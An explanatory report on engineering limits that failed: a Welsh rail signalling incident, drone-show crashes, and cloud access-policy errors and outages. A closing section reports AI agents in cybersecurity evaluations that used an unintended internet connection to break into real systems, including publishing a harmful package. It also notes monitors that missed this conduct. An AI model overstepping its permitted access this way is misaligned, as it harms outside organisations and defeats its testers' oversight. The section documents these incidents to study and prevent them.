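Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train's equipment requested a stretch of track that the train had already released and the system had given to another train. This conflict caused the radio block centre to restart itself, as its designers intended. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The restart wiped the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's volatile memory, and the server should then have sent them again, but it did not.

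Before trains could move, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list and click a button to unlock the system. The software was supposed to keep the button inactive if the restrictions did not match. But the screen showed a green flag for every restriction and the button was active, so normal running resumed at about 11:19 p.m.

The next morning, three trains passed over the line and their drivers reported nothing wrong. At about 10:02, a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the cab display, and a technician then found that no train was receiving any temporary restrictions. Nobody was hurt.

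### What the missing limit did to the warning time

The restriction was there to give people at the crossing enough time. Suppose that they can first see a train when it is 200 m away. The time before it reaches them is the distance divided by the speed:

- at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), 200 / 8.3 ≈ 24 seconds
- at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), 200 / 22.2 = 9 seconds

If the crossing is 10 m long, a person walking at 1.2 m/s needs just over 8 seconds and would get clear with less than a second to spare. Someone walking at 0.8 m/s needs 12.5 seconds and would still be on the crossing when the train arrived. A pedestrian would have to see a train travelling at 80 km/h from 533 m away to have 24 seconds' warning. These distances and walking speeds are illustrative, but the warning time falls by five-eighths at any crossing where a train travels at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h.

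### Why the screen stayed green

The server's program consisted of several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One thread communicated with the signallers' terminal, another communicated with the radio block centre, and the "Operation thread" passed data between them. The Operation thread also compared the restrictions the signallers had entered with those the radio block centre reported back, and the result decided whether a flag was green or red.

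The two outer threads sent a message over their connections every half second, and a watchdog, a program that detects when expected messages stop, raised an alarm if a connection failed. No watchdog supervised the Operation thread, so when it stopped while both connections still worked, there was no alarm. The terminal received new restriction data only when the Operation thread passed on a change, so it kept showing the data from before the restart.

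| | Restrictions in the radio block centre | Restrictions on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 7 | 7 |
| Operation thread stopped | 7 | 7 |
| Radio block centre restarted | 0 | 7 |

A stopped Operation thread did no immediate harm, because the radio block centre still had the restrictions in memory and sent them to trains. RAIB found no limit to how long the system could have run like this. Signallers would have got an error message if they had tried to add or change a restriction, but they had no need to.

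The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. The database held each restriction twice, once by its position in kilometres and once by its distance from a transponder on the track, with the same identifying code on both. When the standby server took over from the main one, the Operation thread matched the two versions. In laboratory tests, the thread stopped if a code had changed and it could not find a matching pair. An error message, "unknown exception", then appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual covered this message.

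RAIB could not prove this explanation, because the staff who restored the service deleted the database and did not save the server's event log. They had no guidance on what to keep. However, when the supplier's engineers tried other failures on a replica of the system, none matched what had happened in Wales.

The signallers had one clue, which was how the flags came back after a restart. Normally, the flags turned red, disappeared, and came back green one at a time as each restriction loaded. With the Operation thread stopped, they all came back at once, already green. But the signallers' instructions covered only how the flags should look at the end, so they had no reason to watch them return.

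### A check that depended on the fault

The designers knew that the server was not reliable enough by itself. The system had to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest of four, for preventing trains from exceeding a permitted speed. That level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The server was designed only for level 2, and the signallers' comparison with the printed list was meant to make up the difference.

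That could work only if the information on the screen travelled by a different route from the restrictions. Both went through the Operation thread, so the failure that stopped the restrictions from loading also stopped the screen from showing that they were missing. A robot whose two processors both read a mistyped joint limit has the same weakness.

RAIB traced the flaw to a gap in the specifications, which required the screen to always match the radio block centre but did not require the data to take a separate path. The requirements came from engineers in France, and the software developers in Spain probably did not know that a separate path was necessary. The display test did not cover a stopped thread. According to RAIB, separate paths or a watchdog on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

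The radio block centre also failed open, treating the line as having no temporary restrictions when its memory held none. After a restart, an empty list can mean either that there are no restrictions or that none have arrived. The designers could have removed this ambiguity by making the radio block centre wait for a complete list with a stated number of entries, even if that number was zero. With the Operation thread stopped, no such list would have arrived and the trains would have stayed where they were.

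### The repair

After the incident, staff at Machynlleth entered all the restrictions by hand following each restart and sent out a test train to confirm them. Later, they instead restarted the system a second time and checked the loaded restrictions on a separate data logger, which recorded what the computers sent each other. Maintenance staff also checked every day that the restrictions were reaching trains.

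The permanent repair was to store the temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. Stewart (2024), in a letter from the UK rail regulator, reports that the new system had been in use since May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident, and that tests had shown it eliminated this failure. The regulator relied more on an assessment of whether the developers had followed the standards for railway software than on those tests, because no amount of ordinary testing can guarantee that software works.

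Engineers had already made this change on a French high-speed line that used a version of the same server. Track maintenance staff there entered the restrictions at a different site from the signallers, and would have had to verify them at the signallers' request after every restart. Non-volatile memory spared them that work and incidentally removed the danger. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, did not consider the change necessary in Wales because the signallers there could check the screen.

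The seven speed restrictions were still classified as temporary, although Network Rail, which owns the line, had introduced them between 2014 and 2016. Under the industry standard, temporary restrictions should last no more than six months. Network Rail had not made these permanent because it was planning to close or upgrade the crossings. Permanent speed limits were already stored in non-volatile memory and survived every restart, so these seven would presumably have survived too if Network Rail had reclassified them.

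Non-volatile memory can also preserve a wrong list, so signallers still need a display that shows what the trains receive. The operator of HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, told the regulator that when its signallers' computer restarts, it takes the status of every restriction from the trackside equipment that enforces them. Unlike the Cambrian line's equipment, which failed open, HS1's trackside equipment fails closed. If it restarts, it automatically applies all the protections that signallers can set remotely in its area.

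### The drone show in Orlando

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a Christmas show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided soon after take-off and fell. One, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes hurried preparations for a show with 500 drones, about five of which were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show, then rebooted the whole fleet. Every system showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. A green status evidently did not mean that a drone had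 the right file. The first sign of trouble was that the drones did not rise in even layers as planned.

The investigators later gave more weight to where the crew had placed the show. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news report on their findings, gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site. The centre in the software was about 5 m off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during take-off. When somebody adjusted the centre, two of the 500 drones did not receive the update.

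The show's heading was also wrong by about 7°, which brought the flight area about 18 m closer to the spectators. The effect of such an error grows with distance. If a show turns through an angle θ, a point at a distance r from the pivot moves by:

d = 2 × r × sin(θ / 2)

For 7°, this is about 0.12 × r. A drone 10 m from the pivot would be only 1.2 m out of place, which is hard to see on a launch site. The rotation alone would move a drone by 18 m only if the drone were about 147 m from the pivot.

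The geofence, the boundary the drones were not supposed to cross, turned with the show, so a drone that followed its rotated path exactly would have stayed inside the fence while flying too close to the crowd. If the crew had set the fence separately, for example by measuring from the crowd barrier, entering the wrong heading would not have moved it.

The fence was also too far out, because the show used a margin of 5 m instead of Sky Elements' standard 1 m. The larger margin was more dangerous, presumably because it measured how far drones could stray beyond their planned paths before they reached the fence. At worst, this error would have put the fence 4 m closer to the audience, on top of the 18 m from the rotation.

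Twelve days before the show, the company had reduced the margin from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The old limit therefore remained in force, as on the hospital pumps that kept outdated drug libraries. The standard setup that day included checking that all the show computers had matching, up-to-date software. Either that check did not cover the margin or nobody compared the laptop's margin with the company's new standard.

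The misplaced centre and missing flight data led to the collisions, and the errors in the heading and the margin left less space between the drones and the crowd. A correct geofence might not have stopped the drone that hit the boy, because a geofence works by sending the drone a command, and a drone with broken propellers cannot carry it out. Distance protects people from a drone that is out of control, and the crew had less of it than they thought.

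WDBO reports that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify critical settings before launch. The company has since introduced one, along with more setup time and pilot training. Checking which file each drone held would have revealed the unsent file and the two drones without the update. It would not have revealed the wrong centre or heading, because the drones would have reported the same wrong values. To find those errors, the crew could have compared each drone's measured position on the ground with its starting position in the software.

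### Melbourne and Sydney

A limit can also be missing from the software. On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s (15.6 knots). *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, found that the wind exceeded this limit shortly after launch and was more than twice the limit in the show area.

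In Melbourne, the ground control computer displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot did not know it was there and did not look at it. The software did not compare the wind speed with the limit or raise an alert, so that was left to the pilot. The signallers in Wales, by contrast, looked at the right screen but saw the wrong information.

The pilot knew about the limit and, the night before the show, had cut a test flight down to a short hover because of the wind. On the day of the show, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots with a handheld instrument at ground level. The pilot pointed out that they had not tested for gusts at the show's altitude, but the crew took no more readings. There were many distractions, including questions from the client and a late change to the flight path to avoid a boat's mast.

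An alert might have helped, but there was little time. The drones began moving from the launch site to the show area 56 seconds after the pilot gave the launch command, including a 10-second countdown. By then, the computer had reported more than 120 drones out of position. The pilot's first command to hold position had no effect because the pilot had not selected any drones. An alert could also have been lost among the other messages, as happened at Citigroup. Software that kept the swarm over the launch site until the wind was within the limit would probably be more effective.

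The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alert. The manufacturer replied that this was technically possible and that it was considering the feature for a future release. The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind before a show and has two approved pilots at every performance.

It is less clear whether a limit failed in Sydney, where 89 drones fell into Darling Harbour during the Vivid festival in late May 2026. Nelson (2026), in *Earth-Bound*, reports that the operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio conditions after take-off. It said this made the drones' positions less accurate, and that a number of them carried out a failsafe landing. If so, a protective function detected a problem and responded as its designers intended. The company was still investigating at the beginning of June.

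Skymagic said that no drone had left the safety boundary. A witness told Australia's ABC that the drones seemed well outside their flying zone and fell within metres of people. Both could be reporting honestly, because a geofence check uses the drone's own estimate of its position. If that estimate was wrong, the flight records could show a drone inside the boundary when it was outside. Video of the show and the places where the drones came down would be better evidence than those records.

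## Misconfigured policies in cloud computing

In cloud computing, a company rents storage and computing power from a provider and uses them over the internet. Access policies are sets of written rules that determine who may read, change or delete the company's data. A rule that is too broad can let strangers read private files, usually without any sign of trouble. The software that enforces the rules can also fail and reject legitimate requests, as happened in large outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare in 2025.

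### How a policy allows or refuses a request

When a person or program asks for a file, the provider's software compares the request with every rule that applies to it. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, describes the logic of its own system:

1. AWS refuses every request by default, except those from the account's root user, who has full access.
2. A request succeeds only if a rule explicitly allows it.
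3. A rule that explicitly refuses the request overrides any rule that allows it.

For an ordinary user, the result is therefore:

allowed = (at least one "allow" rule matches) and (no "deny" rule matches)

The order of the rules makes no difference. A request that matches ten "allow" rules and one "deny" rule fails.

AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes requests refused by a "deny" rule from requests refused by default because no rule matched. If somebody later adds an "allow" rule that accidentally covers the request, it overrides the default refusal but not a "deny" rule.

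Administrators can attach a policy to a user or to the data. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, a request needs an "allow" from only one of these policies. A loose policy on the data can therefore give a user access even if the security team has carefully limited what the user's own policy allows.

AWS also has a policy called a permissions boundary, which caps what a user may do, but it has an exception that is easy to overlook. If a policy on the data grants access directly to a named user in the same account, the user gets that access even when the boundary does not include it. The boundary does apply if the policy grants the access to a role, an identity that people or programs take on temporarily. An administrator who assumes the boundary always applies has therefore set a looser limit than intended.

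### One wildcard in a four-rule policy

Suppose a medical clinic keeps its files in one cloud storage system with three folders: appointments, patient records, and leaflets for the public website. The clinic writes four rules, in which an asterisk is a wildcard that matches any file name.

| Rule | Effect | Who | Action | Files | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Receptionists | Read, write | appointments/* | None |
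| 2 | Allow | Doctors | Read, write | records/* | On the clinic's network |
| 3 | Allow | Anyone | Read | * | None |
| 4 | Deny | Anyone | Delete | records/* | None |

The author wanted rule 3 to make the leaflets public and should have written "leaflets/*". The asterisk alone covers all three folders. When a stranger on the internet asks to read a patient's record, the software goes through these steps:

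1. It looks for a "deny" rule that matches. Rule 4 covers deleting records, and the stranger wants to read one, so it does not apply.
2. It looks for an "allow" rule that matches. Rules 1 and 2 do not, because the stranger is neither a receptionist nor a doctor.
3. Rule 3 matches, because it lets anyone read any file.
4. With one "allow" and no "deny", the software hands over the record.

Four requests show how little of this the clinic would notice:

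| Request | Rule 3 as written | Rule 3 with leaflets/* |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads a leaflet | Allowed | Allowed |
| A stranger reads a patient record | Allowed | Refused |
| A doctor at home reads a patient record | Allowed | Refused |
| A receptionist deletes a patient record | Refused | Refused |

The website and the protection against deleting records both work, but rule 3 lets anyone, including doctors, read the records from anywhere. A reviewer who read only rule 2 would conclude that doctors can open records only at the clinic, because that rule still contains the right restriction.

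A missing condition can expose data too. If rule 3 were correct but rule 2 lacked the network condition, a thief with a doctor's password could read the records from anywhere.

The clinic could add a fifth rule, a "deny" rule that stops anyone who is not a doctor from reading the records. This would keep strangers out even if rule 3 stayed wrong. But a "deny" rule can also shut out people who need access. If whoever wrote the rule forgot the nurses, no "allow" rule could let them in, and somebody would have to correct the "deny" rule itself. The clinic would at least learn of this mistake quickly, because the nurses would complain.

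A careful reader can work out the result of four rules by hand, but a large company may have thousands, spread over users, roles and storage systems. Cloud providers have therefore built tools that use automated proof to check a policy against every possible request.

### Excess permissions at Capital One

In 2019, an attacker stole data on 100 million customers of the American bank Capital One, which stored the data with AWS. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, the attacker was arrested in July 2019 after the bank alerted the FBI. A jury later convicted the attacker of seven federal crimes.

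Amazon explained the attack in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that August. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes AWS's head of security, Stephen Schmidt, who wrote that the attack occurred because Capital One had misconfigured a firewall. He added that the bank had made it worse by setting permissions that were "likely broader than intended". The firewall error let the attacker in, and the permissions affected how much data the attacker could reach.

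Amazon had an interest in blaming its customer. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed with the company and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, quotes their argument that Amazon shared some responsibility because it had failed to secure its services against server-side request forgery. In this attack, an outsider tricks a server into sending requests on the outsider's behalf. Schmidt denied in his letter that such forgery was the primary factor.

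The two explanations are compatible. A better defence at AWS might have stopped this method of attack, while narrower permissions would have reduced the loss whatever method the attacker used. An access policy gives an intruder using a program's identity the same access as the program itself. If the program needs 5 folders out of 1,000 but has permission to read them all, a break-in exposes 200 times as many folders as the program needs.

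The *Consent Order* (2020) from the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that around 2015 the bank had failed to establish effective risk assessment before it moved its systems to the cloud. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not report effectively on those they did find. The board failed to hold managers accountable for some of the concerns that the auditors raised. Capital One paid a penalty of $80 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order does not mention excess permissions, so the evidence for them is mainly Amazon's letter.

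Companies can look for excess permissions by comparing what each program may do with what its logs show it doing. A permission unused for 90 days is a candidate for removal, but it may belong to a job that runs once a year. Deleting it would break that job months later, when people have forgotten the change. Asking the program's owner first takes longer but avoids some of these failures.

### What support cases reveal

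Researchers have struggled to measure how common configuration errors are. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) described these errors as among the dominant causes of system failures. It also noted that few studies of real cases existed, mainly because organisations had not recorded past errors rigorously.

*An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) reports that configuration problems account for 27% of support cases at a major US storage company. It also cites a study of Hadoop, software that spreads large computing jobs over many machines, in which misconfigurations were the leading cause of failures, measured by the number of customer cases and by the time support staff spent on them.

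These figures are weak evidence about access rules that are too broad, because customers contact support when something stops working, and the clinic's rule 3 does not stop anything. The 27% is also a share of support cases, so it does not show how many configurations contain an error. Support records are better evidence about errors that interrupt a service, such as one in the same paper that left customers in western Europe without Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than two hours.

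### Blank fields at Google Cloud

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud began rejecting requests around the world because Service Control, a program that checks limits, kept crashing. Service Control helps check that each request is authorised and that the customer is within its quota, the limit on how much of a service it may use. Ventrata, whose customers' checkouts and payments were affected, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

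Google added new quota checks to Service Control on 29 May. Engineers installed the new code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during this rollout because it needed a type of policy that did not yet exist. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added such a policy with fields left blank by mistake. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read a value that was not there and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

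Like the empty list of speed restrictions in Wales, a blank field in a quota policy is ambiguous. It could mean that the customer has no limit, that the limit is zero, or that somebody forgot to enter it. Google's program had no instructions for handling a blank field. If it had rejected the new policy and kept the previous one, customers would probably have noticed nothing.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. The new checks had an emergency switch, which Google calls a "red button", and within 40 minutes the engineers had used it to turn the checks off everywhere. This was sensible because the checks were two weeks old and presumably nobody relied on them yet.

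One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database that held the policies. Google had not programmed them to wait a random and increasing time between attempts, which would have spread out the load. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so Google posted its first notice to customers about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

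Google promised to redesign Service Control so that its functions are isolated from each other and fail open. Failing open seems right for a quota, because the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. It would be bad for authorisation checks, because strangers could then read other people's data. Isolating the functions lets engineers choose a different response for each.

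Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting* says developers who build services on Service Control have the same choice when their server cannot reach it: ignore the error or refuse the request. But if Service Control replies with an internal error, the guidance is to pass the error on to the user, so the request fails. A developer who has chosen to fail open may therefore still lose service in an outage if Service Control can be reached but returns internal errors.

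### A file too large for Cloudflare's limit

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). Website owners can block visitors based on the model's score. The model uses a file that lists the traits, called features, it should consider. The software generates a new file every five minutes so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

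Cloudflare (2025) explains that the software had a limit of 200 features because it reserves memory for them in advance. The model used about 60. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate features from a second part of the database. The new file contained more than 200 features, and at 11:28 UTC websites began to show visitors error pages.

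Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, well within the limit, and the company's account does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, the limit correctly detected an obviously wrong file, but the software was written as if this error could not happen, so it stopped. It could have discarded the file and continued with the one from five minutes earlier.

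The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some parts of it still produced good files, and every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. The repeated failures looked like an attack, and the company's status page, which runs outside its network, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers restored most traffic at 14:30 by distributing an older file.

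Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two reacted differently to the same file. The new version returned errors, while the old one let requests continue but gave each a bot score of zero. Websites that did not use the score were unaffected, but those that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. For those websites, the old software was failing open but the result was closer to failing closed. The zero was a default that looked like a real measurement, much like the −1 that replaced a missing price on the Citigroup trader's screen. A default at the other end of the scale would have let in the bots instead.

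Other products failed in ways that suited their purpose better. Cloudflare's login service refused new logins but let people who had already logged in continue, and nobody reached a protected application without authentication. The email filter lost one of its sources of information and caught less spam, but it kept delivering mail.

Failing closed also kept out people who could have helped. Customers could not log in to change their Cloudflare settings because the login page depended on another product that had failed. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, adds that the company's own security systems stopped staff from reaching the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

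### Open, closed or out of date

A program that cannot use a new configuration can keep using the previous one instead of failing open or closed. In May 2026, Cloudflare described this approach, which it calls "fail stale", as its new standard. If the old configuration is missing too, the software fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot detector fails open in that case.

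The best fallback depends on what the check protects:

| Check that breaks | Fail open | Fail closed | Use the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Some customers exceed their share | All requests fail | Old quotas apply |
| Bot score | More bots get through | Websites go down | The model may miss new bots |
| Login permission | Strangers may get in | Staff cannot work | A dismissed employee may keep access |
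| Filter on an AI model's answers | Users may see harmful answers | Users get no answers | The old filter rules apply |

Falling back to the previous version is usually the best choice for quotas and bot scores, because a file from five minutes ago is nearly as good as a new one. It is less safe when the change was urgent, such as withdrawing a newly dismissed employee's access. The software also needs to raise an alarm whenever it falls back. Otherwise it could reject every update for months without anyone noticing that its limits were out of date.

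The AI filter in the table resembles a recent case. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for all of its Gemini models. Certain requests caused the filter to lose capacity, and many customers received errors for nearly two hours. The system seems to have failed closed, since customers apparently did not receive unfiltered answers. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, who then restored the previous configuration. If the filter had failed open, the models would have kept answering, and the alert might have come much later.

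### What a gradual rollout can miss

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and the system reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and could reach most of the network within seconds. Google had made the same distinction in June, when it released the code gradually but not the policy.

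On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare changed the configuration of a security tool while trying to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular framework for building websites. The change interrupted service for 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. A slower rollout would have limited the damage, but customers would have waited longer for protection. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to make changes almost instantly, and now releases most internal configuration changes in stages.

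Releasing a file in stages of a few minutes can greatly reduce disruption. In November, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors. If the bad file had gone to 1% of the network and engineers had withdrawn it after ten minutes, the disruption would have affected 1% of the traffic for about an eighteenth of the time. Such a delay is also very short compared with the weeks that some hospital pumps wait for new dose limits.

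But a gradual rollout reveals only the faults it triggers. Google's new quota code reached every region without trouble because no policy used it. A rule can also work in normal conditions and fail only in an unusual one, as happened at a Google data centre in Britain on 20 October 2026.

The data centre had two main power feeds, A and B, and generators that an automatic controller was meant to start if both failed. Workers had opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs, so all the power came from feed A. A damaged underground cable then cut off feed A. In simplified form, the controller's rule and the correct one were:

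- **As configured:** start the generators if A has no voltage and B has no voltage.
- **Correct:** start the generators if A has no voltage or its breaker is open, and B has no voltage or its breaker is open.

The sensor on feed B was on the supply side of the open breaker, where the cable was still live, so the controller detected a healthy supply that could not reach the building, and the generators stayed off. A backup controller gave the same result because it ran identical logic and shared the sensors. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely, but the controller blocked this because of the voltage on feed B. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes, and the main disruption took just over six hours to resolve.

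A generator test with both breakers closed would not have revealed the missing condition, because cutting both feeds would have removed the voltage at both sensors and the generators would have started. To find the missing condition, the engineers would have had to open one breaker and then cut the other feed.

The clinic's rule 3 would also pass a gradual rollout. Automatic monitoring of a rollout checks for errors and slow responses, and a policy that lets strangers read patient records causes neither. The number of refused requests might fall, which would look like an improvement. Before releasing the policy, the clinic could send a few requests that it expects the system to refuse, including one from outside its network for a made-up patient's record.

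## Hand-written limits around AI models and AI-driven robots

A careless access rule like the clinic's does no harm until somebody makes a request that it wrongly allows. AI agents make such requests more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own work and use of tools to achieve what a user wants. In 2026, several agents found an internet connection that their testers believed was closed, then broke into real organisations' systems.

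People write several kinds of limit around an agent:

| Limit | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule | No connections outside the test network | Network software |
| Permission list | The agent may change files only in one folder | The software that runs the agent's commands |
| Numeric limit on a machine | A robot arm's maximum speed | The machine's driver or safety controller |
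| Instruction in the prompt | "You should not access the internet" | The model itself |

The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, because no separate monitor enforces it.

### Permission lists

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files without asking but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show that people approved dangerous ones. But someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row is unlikely to read the next one carefully, as Citigroup found with its pop-up warnings.

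Anthropic then added a fixed boundary. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in the user's project, but has no network access by default. This cut the number of requests users saw by 84%.

A fixed boundary doesn't depend on the user's attention, but somebody has to draw it correctly. Claude Cowork, a related product for office work, had a list of permitted internet addresses that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. That service also stores files for other customers, so the software could enforce the list exactly as written and still let a user's files end up in another customer's account. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission for everything the address can do, and lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

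### Tests with an open internet connection

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information from another machine. The testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks, so they rely on the test network being sealed.

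In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The same outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first public account, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July, though the earliest of the four incidents happened in January.

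This limit was stated in the prompt but was not in force. Like the green flags on the Welsh signallers' screen, the statement indicated a protection that nobody had confirmed on the network itself.

The prompts also did not state which systems were part of the exercise, and in one scenario the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the company usually checks for such overlaps but missed this little-known site. Even a careful check can go out of date, because people register new website names every day.

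OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular and broke into a real website. It contrasts this with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which connected its agents to the internet on purpose so that they could download tools. The institute named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later.

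### What the models did

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have happened on a sealed network. But an open connection does not force a model to attack anyone, and the four models behaved differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. An internal research model also decided that it was in a simulation, but stopped when it realised that its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task when its target went offline, and seven more times later, but it had no way to do so and attacked other systems instead.

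In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the prompts had misinformed them. It revised this view after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it did so in only about 5% of reruns from the same point.

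The false statement in the prompt still mattered, because a model told it has no internet access has a reason to take a real website for an imitation. The error therefore both removed the barrier and weakened the main remaining protection, the model's judgement. Better information would have helped in at least one case, since Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

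Anthropic later built a simulated version of the misconfigured test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and the models correctly identified the environment as simulated. Even so, the rates are too high to rely on a model's restraint instead of a sealed network.

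### Why agents find rare openings

Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run has the same small probability p of an incident, the probability of at least one in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of runs | Probability of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
| 141,006 | 99.8% |

This is a simplification, since four of the six runs used the same scenario, but it shows why an engineer who watched 50 runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. Irregular also says the incidents usually began late in a run, after hundreds of steps. An engineer could have found the connection in seconds by trying to open an outside website from the test machine.

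A person doing ordinary work on that machine might never have used the open connection for anything harmful. The agents, however, had instructions to break into something, and several could not reach the intended target. This second fault helped make the connection dangerous, because an agent that is blocked often looks for another way to finish the task, whereas a human tester would probably have reported that the exercise was broken.

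According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Mythos 5.1's better results suggest that such models do not necessarily take those routes, but an administrator can no longer assume that an obscure gap in the limits will stay unused.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to:

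- verify that the network is sealed before every evaluation
- have the model search for weaknesses in the test environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment
- confirm that the task can be solved
- state in the prompt what is in and out of scope
- monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves that scope

Anthropic also wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody opens the connection by mistake, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

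Irregular plans to recheck its scenarios before each run, including the names in them. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

The effectiveness of live monitoring depends on what information the monitor receives. When Anthropic ran one of its existing after-the-fact monitors on records of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was hidden. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably.

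People can also dismiss a correct warning. When automated checks flagged faults in some of Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes treated the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Five written rules for a robot

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested language models directing a humanoid robot whose safety limits were written only in the prompt. An operator gave a command, and the model chose which of the robot's functions to use and at what speed. The prompt included instructions to check the sensors before every movement and to put five safety rules above any command.

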